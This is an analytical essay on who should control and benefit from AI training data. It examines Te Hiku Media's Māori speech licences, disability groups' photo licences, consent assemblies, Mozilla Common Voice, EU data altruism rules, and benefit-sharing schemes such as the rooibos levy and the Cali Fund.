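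They then wanted transcripts, but few people knew the language well enough to write down what the old speakers said. Speech recognition software could help, but training it requires speech that somebody has already transcribed. So they started with written sentences and recorded people reading them aloud. Many learners who couldn't have transcribed an elder could do this, and a model can learn equally well from these recordings.

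Te Hiku first explained the project to the elders, won their support and recorded them reading phrases at the station, as NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* recounts. That didn't produce enough speech, so the team contacted every Māori group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to whichever submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. One of them, the educator Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases and remembers Te Hiku promising, "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

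The first model recognised Māori with 86% accuracy. Te Hiku's system later reached 92%, and 82% for speakers who mix Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026). A researcher in the Cook Islands, where people speak a related language, built on the recordings and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech.

Community authority does not explain all of this, since there was also a prize and the contest was fun. But Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who later joined the team, thinks only a Māori organisation could have done it, and the speed of the response makes that believable.

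### Why Te Hiku keeps its data closed

Te Hiku refused to publish the corpus for anyone to download, as many researchers would have done. It argues in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) that most Indigenous people lack the computers, money and training to benefit from open data, while large companies have all three. An open release would therefore help the companies most, and Māori might end up buying products made from their own voices.

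Te Hiku calls itself a *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings rather than their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence requires organisations that want the data to respect Māori values, keep within what contributors consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona adds the aim of building Māori capability. Te Hiku has separate versions of the licence for its tools. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers a service that lets other companies' software use Te Hiku's speech models, the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a transcription website, and a third covers Rongo, a pronunciation app. Anyone who wants to use the Papa Reo service must first sign a legally binding agreement.

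| | Permitted | Forbidden | Guardian of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's speech data | Access for organisations that accept the terms above | Open download | Te Hiku |
| Papa Reo service | Building apps that recognise Māori speech | Surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data, anything else contrary to Māori data sovereignty | Whoever submits the data |
| Kaituhi | Transcribing recordings and sharing them within one's own organisation | Building Māori datasets or language models | Whoever uploads the data |
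| Rongo | Practising on a phone, with the option of sharing recordings with Te Hiku | Use by Te Hiku for anything outside its stated values and the revival of the language | Te Hiku, for shared recordings only |

The Rongo app keeps a learner's recordings on her phone unless she chooses to share them. If she does, Te Hiku Media may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. She has about as much control as a UK Biobank volunteer, since she agrees once to a group of related purposes and the steward decides the specific uses. Te Hiku describes the licence as "living" and says it will change over time, so, like the volunteer, she risks agreeing to a framework that may not last. She has better reason to accept that risk if she belongs to one of the five tribes, because their trustees oversee Te Hiku.

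Te Hiku has also had to accept conditions. In 2024 it got access to recordings from New Zealand's public broadcaster. The terms included that nobody should profit from the access and that Te Hiku could not reuse the material beyond what the parties had agreed (RNZ, 2024).

Refusing open release has drawbacks. Te Hiku trained its first speech model by adapting an open one from the Mozilla Foundation, so it benefited from the kind of sharing it declines to do. Its argument about unequal resources answers much of this objection, but is weaker when a small Indigenous group also wants the data and has to ask for it. Kevin Scannell, who works on reviving Irish, points out that language tools do the most good when everyone has them on their phones, and Jones accepts that Te Hiku will eventually have to deal with large technology companies. Communities that restrict access to their knowledge to protect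 it can also end up keeping it from their own people, a risk acknowledged in the 2022 account.

The refusal also couldn't keep the Māori language out of other companies' models. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition system, on web audio that included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's contest collected. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes on his technology blog, they ask who gave anyone the right to build on Indigenous data and then release the result. The licence covers the data Te Hiku holds, so it couldn't stop a company that could get Māori audio without asking Te Hiku.

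### The tribal leaders' safeguards

Tribal leaders have tried to get similar protection from the government. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the trust that handles data for the national forum of iwi leaders, published AI safeguards in October 2025. The safeguards add to the *Māori data governance model* that Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023) wrote for the same trust.

According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the trust wants public agencies to check their AI systems regularly for bias, be open about the algorithms they use, and be able to change or leave a system found to be prejudiced. It also wants a public register of those algorithms, an independent body to monitor them and one AI policy for the whole government. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the trust's lead technician, said that people had handed over data without really giving permission for its use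 in AI, and should know to ask for free and prior consent.

Agencies can ignore these requests, but the requests would cover many more people than a licence does, because government departments hold data on nearly every Māori person, including many who have never heard of Te Hiku.

### Three licences for photographs

Images of disabled people have a history of misuse too. People have turned photographs into jokes and memes, and more recently have used AI to invent influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. Image generators depict disability badly, partly because good pictures are scarce. This gives disability organisations a reason to supply photographs, but they also have reason to fear that the photographs will be misused.

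Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, worked with three such organisations, representing people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each was putting together a dataset of 400 photographs of its community, with descriptions, for training and testing AI. The researchers interviewed each organisation's project leader for about 90 minutes, taught all three the basics of licensing in a group session, and then helped each write a licence in an hour-long call. The leaders could start from either of two standard Creative Commons licences. All three chose the one that requires credit and makes users share adapted versions on the same terms, over the one that lets anyone do anything. They then added their own conditions.

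The three organisations set very different terms. A Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision, many of whose members are children, allowed AI training and accessibility research but banned any modification of the pictures, as well as pornography, defamation and surveillance. The second organisation permitted use by nearly every sector, including the media, but ruled out facial recognition, military and police uses, and attempts to identify the people shown. The third, which represents people with dwarfism, excluded for-profit companies, the media, and entertainment uses such as wrestling and circus acts. It also banned all pharmaceutical use, because it has long refused to help market treatments meant to "correct" dwarfism.

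An outsider would be unlikely to write that last licence. A university ethics committee would probably have thought to restrict pornography and surveillance, but might well have approved medical research with little scrutiny because it seemed the most respectable use.

The licences look weaker as legal documents. The Creative Commons licence that all three chose expressly allows people to modify and sell the material, so the Kenyan ban on modification contradicts the licence it builds on. The leaders also doubted that anyone would enforce the terms, and one asked whether they were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them.

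One project leader from each of the three organisations wrote these licences, not the community as a whole, and only two of the leaders had the disability in question. The leader of the dwarfism organisation worried about leading the community astray. Choksi and colleagues recommend wider deliberation among members in future work.

### A panel to decide for everyone

Unlike a tribe or a charity, the people in a photograph collection scraped from the web have no formal membership or leaders. For such groups, *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "consent assembly", a randomly chosen panel that would decide about data on behalf of everyone affected. Nobody has run one, and the two cases in the paper, including the panels' decisions, are imaginary.

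They adapt it from citizens' assemblies, which have advised governments on questions such as abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw between 30 and 200 of those willing so that the panel resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and income. The members hear from experts and interested parties, debate the question, sometimes over months, and make recommendations.

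A consent assembly would begin with a written request from a regulator or company. A neutral body, perhaps the national data protection authority, would choose the panel and try to include people with different attitudes to privacy. The panel would normally consider a purpose, such as training image generators, because a separate panel for each company would be unworkable. It could accept, refuse or set conditions, and would pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of members supported. Anyone who disliked the outcome could opt out individually. If the technology or the law changed, a new panel would reconsider the decision.

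In one of the imaginary cases, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for photographs that users uploaded years ago. Many of the pictures show people who never joined the platforms, so the panel includes both users and non-users. The regulator also runs a separate panel of women and racialised people, whom AI systems have often treated badly. The main panel refuses, because nobody who uploaded a holiday picture could have expected this use.

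Ingrid's brother would have a place in such a system, which no other design so far gives him. This is its best feature, but several things would need fixing before anyone tried it.

Under the 75% rule, if 60% of a panel objects to a use, neither side has enough votes, so the outcome depends on what the law allowed before the panel met. Where the law already lets companies scrape data, they could continue even though most of the panel objected. After a refusal, a company could also bring a slightly altered plan to a new panel, and then another, unless someone limited the number of attempts.

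A panel chosen purely at random would often leave out small groups. If it had 100 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have no member more than a third of the time. Organisers can reserve places or hold separate panels, but only for groups they have thought of.

Evidence from citizens' assemblies suggests that people can understand hard subjects and reach agreement. There is weaker evidence that people outside an assembly would accept its decision as their own consent. People expect a government to make climate policy for them, but may feel differently about strangers giving away their photographs. Kyi and colleagues concede that the panels would reduce individual choice and might not meet the GDPR's requirement for specific consent. They suggest that panels could instead set defaults that each person could change, which seems more promising.

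### Who speaks for a community?

In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru, a Māori critic of Te Hiku, responds to its campaign against Lionbridge, a translation company that was collecting Māori speech. He praises Te Hiku's work but says it had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language. Māori is an official language that taxpayers spend tens of millions of dollars a year to promote, and he argues that no person or tribe owns it, nor do the Māori people as a whole. He thinks people who want everyone to use a language can't also keep it to themselves.

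Taiuru is critical of the technology companies too. He calls automated translation and voice recognition a form of colonisation, whoever builds them, and retells a traditional story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a gourd and uses it without her permission. These views are hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can colonise the language. Still, the conflict of interest he points to is real. Kukutai says that New Zealand law recognises the language as a treasure belonging to the Māori people, but this doesn't show that a broadcaster in Kaitaia may speak for all of them.

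Te Hiku can reply that it doesn't need to. It claims guardianship of recordings that people chose to give it, and other Māori bodies can look after their own. At the University of Waikato, for example, Te Taka Keegan has withheld a synthetic Māori voice from public release and wants three other tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, to be its guardians. On this view, the right authority is the smallest existing body that covers the people concerned. That works well for an archive of northern elders but less well for the contest, in which Te Hiku invited Māori groups from anywhere and the five far northern tribes became guardians of everyone's voices.

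A more general reply is that every form of representation is imperfect. Elected councils also contain factions and old families with too much influence, yet few people conclude that companies should govern instead. This reply is fair as long as the community's body has some of the things that make councils tolerable, such as elections, published decisions and a way to complain. The tribes have trustees, and the dwarfism organisation has an elected board that votes on major questions. However, the organisation's leader told Choksi and colleagues that long-standing families have extra influence and that getting onto an important committee depends on "who knows who".

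### Members who disagree

When a community agrees to share data but one member refuses, the conflict is fairly easy to resolve, because a steward can require both permissions. The tribes' approval let Te Hiku start, but each of the 2,500 readers still chose to record. Used this way, community authority gives people more protection without taking anything from them.

Social pressure can make consent less free. At one of the disability organisations, leaders often ask for members' consent to share their data in large WhatsApp groups, and Choksi and colleagues see this as a sign of trust and openness. It may be, but refusing in front of a group is harder than refusing in private, and regulators would question whether such consent was freely given. Disagreement can also be damaging. When the dwarfism organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected publicly, others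 filed complaints about them, and a few of those on probation are only now returning, five years later. A leader who remembers this may prefer not to ask members about AI at all.

The harder case is when a member wants her data used in a way her community refuses. A person with dwarfism might welcome drug research and want her photograph to help it. Her organisation's licence forbids this, though she could give another copy to a drug company herself. Similarly, a Māori speaker could have recorded for Lionbridge regardless of Te Hiku's view. In practice, these communities control their own collections and leave their members free to contribute elsewhere. The stronger principle, that the group's rights sometimes prevail over the individual's, would stop the person with dwarfism from giving the company her photograph.

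Whether a community should be able to stop a member from contributing data depends on what she is giving. If she wants to hand over a sacred genealogy, the group has a good claim to refuse, because most of it concerns other people. If she wants to read the news aloud in her own voice, almost everything at stake is hers. Preventing her would treat her as her people's property, which seems at odds with a theory about self-determination. The principles don't include a rule for where to draw the line, and communities will draw it differently.

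### People who share only a website

Choksi and colleagues borrow the term "high-context" for communities that run on long relationships and unwritten rules. Te Hiku's five tribes fit the description, but they were also lucky. Māori are about 17% of New Zealand's population, enough to supply readers and data scientists, and their language is similar enough to English for existing software to work with it. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network for Indigenous AI, points out in the Pulitzer Center article that most other communities are too small to be as lucky. The Makah, on the Pacific coast of North America, for example, have about a dozen speakers of their language left.

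The millions of people who have posted on a large forum have no elders or membership list, and many left years ago. If the forum's most active users voted to sell its archive, it is hard to see why that should bind someone who asked one question about her knee in 2014. Sabrina, the reluctant volunteer moderator, belongs to a group much more like a community, with rules and people who enforce them. Community authority might therefore suit a well-run discussion group but not the platform that hosts it.

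Consent assemblies are meant to fill this gap, and they partly do, because a random panel doesn't need an existing community. But without one, its members would have no shared history with the people they decide for, and those people couldn't bring complaints to them once the panel had gone home. Kyi and colleagues also expect national authorities to run the panels, but a single discussion thread can include people from thirty countries, whose panels could reach different decisions about it.

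The individual opt-out would also work best for people who already know they are in the data. Ingrid's brother could use it only if somebody told him about the letters.

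## The case for an open commons

Every design described so far, including the consent assembly and the archive's yearly letter to Ingrid, gives someone the power to refuse. People who favour an open commons think this power often does more harm than good. They would rather contributors decide what they are happy to share and give it to everybody once, so that nobody has to ask again.

The basic reason supporters give for an open commons is that copying data doesn't use it up. If a student in Kabul and a company in California train models on the same recordings, excluding one wouldn't leave more for the other.

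Permissions are also hard to combine. Suppose a student wants to train a model on all three of the disability organisations' photograph collections, 1,200 pictures in total. Each licence forbids different things, and she has to obey all of them. One bans modification, so she must first find out whether that includes cropping. A large company could pay a lawyer to answer that, or buy different pictures. In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, a paper for the think tank Open Future, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) argue that a shortage of good public data favours companies that already own data or can afford to buy it.

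Open collections can also include languages that the market has neglected. Pashto has more than 60 million speakers, but in mid-2023 Common Voice, Mozilla's open speech collection, held only an hour and a half of it. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) found that the collection held 2,769 hours by the end of 2025. A small laboratory can now start building a Pashto dictation tool without negotiating with anyone.

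### How Common Voice works

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, runs the Common Voice website. A volunteer reads a sentence aloud from the screen, which takes about five seconds in English. About 93% of the English sentences come from Wikipedia. Other volunteers listen to the recording and vote on whether it matches the sentence.

In March 2026 the English collection had 2.57 million clips from 99,724 speakers, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). Volunteers had accepted 73% of the clips and rejected 12%, and the rest had no verdict yet. Speakers can state their age, gender and accent, but most don't. A newer collection, Spontaneous Speech, contains unscripted talk with transcriptions.

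The read speech came to 38,932 hours in 289 languages in December 2025, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025). The June 2026 version added almost 600 hours. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* puts the number of contributors at more than a million.

Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons waiver that gives up all of the rights holder's rights in a work, as far as the law allows. Anyone may copy, change or sell the recordings, or train a model on them, without asking, paying or naming anybody. Two CC0 collections can be merged freely because neither has conditions. The waiver is also permanent, which matters more for a voice recording than for impersonal text, because a voice can identify the speaker.

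Open terms alone don't bring in contributors. According to Mozilla Data Collective's Catalan datasheet, Common Voice has 3,891 hours of Catalan, more than it has of English, from 36,911 speakers. Its Danish datasheet lists 16 hours from 300 speakers, although Denmark is a rich country with good internet access. The licence is the same for both languages, so the difference must have another cause, probably people organising. When Mozilla announced the December release, it congratulated the Pashto, Irish and Galician communities, among others, on their campaigns.

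### Why some communities wanted other terms

A person who reads sentences aloud to help computers understand her language may not want a computer to speak in her voice, but CC0 permits both uses. In a Common Voice forum thread on text-to-speech (TTS), *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*, one writer points out that companies like royalty-free voices because they don't have to pay for each use.

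Communities had been asking Mozilla for other licences, and for a way to share recordings they had collected elsewhere, over the eight years of the project. Some wanted credit, and some wanted share-alike terms, under which adapted versions must carry the same licence. In the summer of 2025 Mozilla told volunteers that it was building a sister platform, Mozilla Data Collective, to offer these choices. (Communities there can also charge for data and control who gets it.)

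Restrictions give a community much less bargaining power when an unrestricted collection of the same language already exists. In December 2025 Mozilla released two collections in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. The ordinary Common Voice recordings are under CC0, while a separate collection, produced under the researcher Lilian Wanzare, has a customised licence called Nwulite Obodo. A company that dislikes the Nwulite Obodo terms can use the CC0 recordings, though they may be less suited to the job.

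Mozilla also changed how people get the open recordings. It had told volunteers that older versions would stay on the Common Voice website and that only future ones would move to the new platform, Mozilla Data Collective. But according to a notice from the Mozilla Foundation, Common Voice is available only through that platform from October 2025. Developers must have an account and accept terms of service, and Mozilla asks researchers who need a particular version to get in touch. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, the page for the Mozilla Foundation's *common voice 13 0* is now empty.

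The English datasheet still lists the licence as CC0, but it also forbids anyone to identify the speakers or to re-host or re-share the recordings. These rules are hard to reconcile with a waiver of all rights. They probably work as a contract with people who download from the platform, in which case they wouldn't bind someone who got a copy from a friend. The forum writer noticed the same weakness before the move, pointing out that CC0 lets others republish the collection whatever Mozilla wants. If someone identifies a speaker, she may still have protection under privacy law, but not under the licence.

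### Open to all, or governed by its users?

People use the word "commons" for two different arrangements. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone, with no rules. Each herder gains the full benefit of adding a cow but bears only part of the damage, so together they ruin the grass. Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, showed that many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems had lasted for centuries because a definite group of users made and enforced rules.

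*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's eight conditions for a lasting commons to AI. Unlike grass on a shared pasture, recordings don't wear out when people download them, but somebody still has to check, document and host them, and that labour can run short. According to Mozilla's *Release live* notice for June 2026, about a quarter of the read clips and 40% of the spontaneous ones needed checking that month. Volunteers had validated only 593 of the 2,275 hours recorded in Spanish, according to Mozilla Data Collective's March datasheet for Spanish.

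One of Ostrom's conditions is clear boundaries, meaning that people know what they share and who may use it. Garrido-Merchán rates collections like Common Voice as strong on this condition. That seems generous, because although everyone can tell which recordings belong to the collection, CC0 lets anyone use them, much as Hardin's pasture was open to every herder. The new accounts set a firmer boundary.

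Another condition is monitoring by people who answer to the users or are users themselves. Common Voice volunteers monitor the recordings well, but they cannot see what a company does with its copy. Accounts can at least show who downloaded one.

Graduated sanctions mean a light penalty for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated offences. Garrido-Merchán finds this the least developed part of AI commons, which can usually do little except exclude people. A steward could start with a private warning, then publish the breach, then withhold the next release. Mozilla issues a new version about every three months, so withholding one would affect a company that wants current data but not a company that needs only one copy.

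Ostrom also found that most people affected by the rules could help change them. Mozilla described its new platform to volunteers early and asked for their thoughts, but being consulted did not give them the power to decide. In this respect, Common Voice is more like a well-run public service than a commons governed by its users.

It is uncertain how far Ostrom's findings apply to training data. Villagers who share a canal see each other often and will need water again next year, whereas a developer may never meet a contributor or return for more data. Garrido-Merchán's ratings are also an interpretation of published work. He calls them a map, "not a measurement", and they don't show that a corpus that met all eight conditions would last longer.

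Tarkowski and Warso offer more practical guidance. They propose six principles for anyone running a dataset as a commons:

- Share as much as possible, with the restrictions needed to protect people.
- Document where the data came from and how people processed it.
- Respect the decisions of those who made the data or appear in it.
- Protect the commons, including the working conditions of those who maintain it, and make sure some value comes back.
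- Keep the quality high, for example by separating human work from machine output.
- Set up a trusted institution and give the community a part in running things.

On this view a commons need not be open to everyone. Tarkowski and Warso place Common Voice and Wikipedia at the open end and UK Biobank at the gated end, where users must apply. They also cite Te Hiku Media, which refuses open release, as an example of a trusted institution. Their approach can therefore cover letters, voices and medical records, but it uses the word "commons" very loosely. UK Biobank's participants don't make its rules, so by Ostrom's standard it is a charity with a good access procedure rather than a commons. A contributor needs to know who can change the terms after she has given her data, and she can't learn that from the label "commons".

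### The EU's legal form for gifts of data

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 gives this kind of generosity a legal form, called "data altruism". The Spanish government's *Data Altruism Organisations* defines it as people consenting to the use of their personal data, or organisations permitting the use of other data, for goals in the general interest, typically improving public health or tackling climate change. They can be compensated only for their costs.

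An organisation that collects such gifts can apply for official recognition. It must be non-profit, legally independent of any for-profit business and able to keep the data secure, and it must separate this work from its other activities, as CTU, the Czech telecoms regulator, explains in *Data altruism*. It must also disclose its aims and funding and obtain explicit, specific and revocable consent, according to datos.gob.es (2026), Spain's public data portal.

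Revocable consent is incompatible with CC0, because a volunteer can't recall a file that thousands of strangers may have copied. The portal's main example, a Barcelona association called DATALOG, avoids this problem for some of its data by having researchers work in a secure environment from which they can't extract anything. That would suit Ingrid's letters better than an open download. Her purpose would still have to count as being in the general interest, and a company's customer-service chatbot probably wouldn't.

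By May 2025 only one organisation had registered as a data altruism organisation, and the European Commission had given up on writing the detailed rulebook that the law called for, as reported in MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025). One likely reason for the low uptake is that registration is voluntary. A charity can already collect data with people's consent, and registering gives it a label and extra duties but no money.

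The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a shorter version of its rules into the Data Act. It would keep one EU register of altruism organisations instead of separate national ones, and let governments fund these organisations. It would drop the rulebook, the duty on governments to have a data altruism policy, and a planned European consent form. Without the form, anyone building a corpus across borders would lose the chance to use one recognised document instead of drafting a new one for each country. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the changes as first proposed would weaken the safeguards meant to make altruism organisations trustworthy.

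These changes are in the same package as the AI training clause, so they too await the European Parliament. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that in October the Parliament's political camps were still far apart. Until the new law passes, the 2022 rules apply, and Malta's public services site still had its registration page up in August.

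### Companies that take and give nothing back

The main objection to an open commons, raised by Te Hiku, is that the richest users gain the most from it. Open Future calls this the "paradox of open", meaning that free sharing can either weaken or strengthen concentrated power. Tarkowski and Warso point to openly licensed photographs of people, which developers used for at least a decade to train facial recognition.

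A defender of the open commons can answer that copying existing recordings takes nothing from anyone, which is true as long as nobody misuses them. But the collection also needs volunteers to make new recordings and check them, and they may stop if they feel exploited.

Share-alike terms are the oldest way of asking for something in return. Wikipedia uses them, so someone who translates an article and publishes the translation must let others reuse it too. They work less well for AI, because it is unclear whether a model counts as an adapted version of the text it was trained on. Tarkowski and Warso warn that the terms may no longer hold at later stages of development. A licence's conditions also matter only to someone who needs the licence, and a developer who can rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining may not need it. Share-alike can also make collections harder to combine,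 since two sets of share-alike terms can contradict each other.

Another proposal is to attach a signal to the data stating what its contributors expect. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a paper written with the Open Source Initiative, recommends developing such "preference signals", along with ways to return value to communities. Contributors to a speech collection could use a signal to ask anyone who trains on it to publish the resulting model or help pay for hosting. A volunteer project could add one with very little money or effort. Unless a law or a large customer required compliance, though, a developer could ignore the signal as easily as a crawler can ignore robots.txt.

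Charging heavy users for a service looks more promising. Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organisation behind Wikipedia, sells large commercial users a dedicated feed of the encyclopedia's content, while everyone else can still read and copy the articles for free. Companies pay for convenience rather than permission, so the arrangement doesn't depend on whether a licence still applies after a model is trained on the content. It suits Wikipedia because the articles change constantly and companies want the latest text. It may suit a speech collection less well, because the recordings change more slowly and a company might need them only once.

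Companies could also contribute labour. A company that uses the Spanish recordings might pay people to check the 1,700 hours that volunteers haven't validated. This would improve the collection for everyone else too, though the volunteers who read the sentences would still receive nothing.

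## The case for a share of the returns

Volunteers who read sentences aloud for Common Voice have at least agreed to give their recordings away. Reddit's users were writing to each other, and the company later licensed their posts to AI developers. According to *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026), Reddit had made $203 million from these licences by early 2024 and paid none of it to the people who wrote the posts.

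Many people find this unfair even if it was legal, and want contributors to get a share of the returns, an arrangement called benefit-sharing.

Publicly known deals like Reddit's rarely mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material. Jia and colleagues collected 73 deals in which the owners of news archives, pictures, academic papers or user posts sold data for AI. Only six mentioned sharing revenue, and only one of those six has a public figure, $2,500. Fifteen of the other deals disclosed sums, totalling $677.3 million. Many contracts are secret, and the collection leans towards large American and English-language deals, so the true proportions may differ.

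### Why contributors might be owed something

Reddit's data is worth licensing because of the posts its users wrote. Reddit stored and organised the posts, the developer supplied computers and engineers, and everyone who did that work was paid. The users' writing was just as necessary, but they got nothing, mainly because they took no part in the negotiations. A developer can negotiate with one company but not with millions of strangers. Jia and colleagues add that records of who made what tend to get lost as data changes hands, and that owners often sell for a lump sum, which leaves the makers with no share of later earnings.

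Reddit could reply that its users got a free forum in return. Jia and colleagues accept that people may trade data for a service, but argue that the company should be open about what the data is worth, especially when it uses the data for something beyond the service. This seems right at least for older posts, because someone who joined a forum in 2012 could not have expected AI training to be part of the trade. People who join today have a weaker complaint, since such deals have been in the news for years.

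A developer could remove any single post from a corpus of a trillion words without noticing a difference. That isn't a good reason to pay its writer nothing, because the same reasoning would apply to every writer, and without all of them Reddit would have had no data to sell. So the argument from fairness supports a claim by the writers as a group much better than a claim by any one of them.

Newspaper publishers argue from competition as well as fairness. NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of Dutch commercial news publishers, told the Dutch technology news site IO+ that its members spend €400 million a year on journalists' salaries. It fears that journalism will be "outcompeted by the work of our journalists", because chatbots trained on the articles can answer readers' questions instead of the newspapers. Jia and colleagues similarly predict that the supply of good data in general will shrink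 if the people who make it get nothing. This is plausible for newspapers, which have salaries to pay, but less obvious for forum posts, which people have always written for free. Whether payment makes volunteers more or less willing to give is a separate question.

### Forms a benefit can take

Money is only one possible return. The table shows what Ingrid might get if the archive licensed her letters to the company that wants a customer-service chatbot.

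| Form | What Ingrid would get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | A fixed sum when she hands over the letters | Nobody yet knows what the letters are worth, so the sum may be far too low |
| Royalty | A share of what the archive or the company later earns | The company may earn nothing, or may count its earnings in a way that leaves little to share |
| Free access | Use of the finished chatbot without charge | She has no use for a customer-service chatbot |
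| Credit | Her name in the published description of the corpus | It tells readers whose brother the letters are about |
| Training | A course, perhaps in digitising family papers | It helps only if she has the time and wants the skill |
| A seat in governance | A vote on the committee that approves developers | She may be one contributor among ten experts |

People want different things in return for their data. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who founded Mozilla Data Collective, told Axios that some communities care less about a fee than about limits on who can use it (*Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective*). Some want to restrict use to projects in their own region, some want to restrict it to researchers, and others accept commercial use by anyone except a technology giant. Institutions may prefer influence to money. The KB, the national library of the Netherlands, provided out-of-copyright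 texts for a Dutch language model and got a say in the project through its "content board".

### What companies have paid for plants and genes

Biology has a much longer record of benefit-sharing than AI. Companies used plants, and local people's knowledge of them, to make medicines, foods and cosmetics without asking or paying. Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992 and its Nagoya Protocol in 2010 partly to stop this, as *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (2019) recounts.

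The protocol works through contracts. Where national law requires it, a company that wants a plant, or the traditional knowledge that goes with it, must get permission and then negotiate "mutually agreed terms", which settle what the providers get in return. The protocol sets no price and collects no money. Companies make any payments under separate contracts, so there is no single total to compare with Reddit's.

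One such contract covers rooibos, a South African herbal tea. The industry was built on knowledge from the San and the Khoi, the oldest known populations of southern Africa. In 2010 the South African San Council claimed a share of the benefits, and the National Khoisan Council later joined the claim. Researchers commissioned by the government advised the industry to negotiate or risk losing its licence to operate. The two sides reached an agreement in 2019.

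Tea processors now pay a levy of 1.5% on top of what they pay farmers for harvested rooibos. According to the South African government's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone*, the first year's levy came to just over 12.2 million rand, which the government divided equally between a San trust and a Khoi trust. The University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos* reports that bursaries, jobs and mentoring, by contrast, were only to be "explored".

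The levy brings in about $700,000 a year. *SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough* (Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives, 2025) argues that much of this money doesn't reach people with a strong claim to it. Many small-scale farmers have deep historical ties to the plant, but they took no part in the negotiations, and the final agreement includes them only through the National Khoisan Council. They get 5% of the benefits and, because they grow rooibos, also have to contribute to the levy. Some don't accept that the councils speak for them, and others don't think of themselves as Khoi or San. The white-dominated industry still grows about 93% of the tea. Wynberg and colleagues have worked with these farmers for decades and take their side, but any scheme that pays a group can run into the same dispute over who speaks for it.

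The rooibos industry is also unusually easy to charge. Ten processors buy the crop, the government can refuse them a permit, and the source of the tea is obvious. Genetic sequences are much more like a training corpus. Scientists read the DNA of plants, animals and microbes and put the results in open databases, where companies anywhere can copy them for free. A company may compare thousands of sequences to develop one enzyme, and nobody could say which country or community supplied the sequence that mattered.

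Governments therefore gave up on tracing each sequence. The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025, asks companies in industries that depend on such data for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover, regardless of which sequences they used. Its designers said it might raise a billion dollars a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firm Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085, and TierraViva AI, also British, gave $1,000. For most of its first year the fund had received only promises, and UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) lists TierraViva's $1,000 as the only contribution up to the end of 2025.

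Payment is voluntary, which explains much of companies' reluctance to contribute. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, points out that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet says no country has a law that encourages contributions. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they want proof of payment that national authorities will accept, so that they don't pay twice. The pharmaceutical industry's federation objects to the fund's design, which it says overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how firms use the data.

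The fund's intended beneficiaries face a long wait for money. The CBD's draft decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, proposed by the president of the October 2026 UN biodiversity conference in Armenia, would reserve half of the money for Indigenous peoples and local communities. It would allow payments before the next conference, in 2028, only if the fund reached $150 million. At the rate the fund received money in its first 20 months, reaching that amount would take about 35,000 years.

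Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, since governments could still pass laws to support it. Rooibos and genetic data also differ in too many ways for compulsion alone to explain the gap between $700,000 a year and $7,085. Still, the Cali Fund is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI companies will pay contributors voluntarily, because almost nobody has paid into it even though its rates are low and its cause is popular.

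### Half the revenue of a Dutch model

GPT-NL is a Dutch language model that TNO, a research organisation, is building with public-sector partners. It trains only on material that its developers have positive permission to use. TNO announced in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) that publishers in NDP Nieuwsmedia would supply archives from more than 30 news titles, and that the news agency ANP would join them. TNO expected this to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text available for training.

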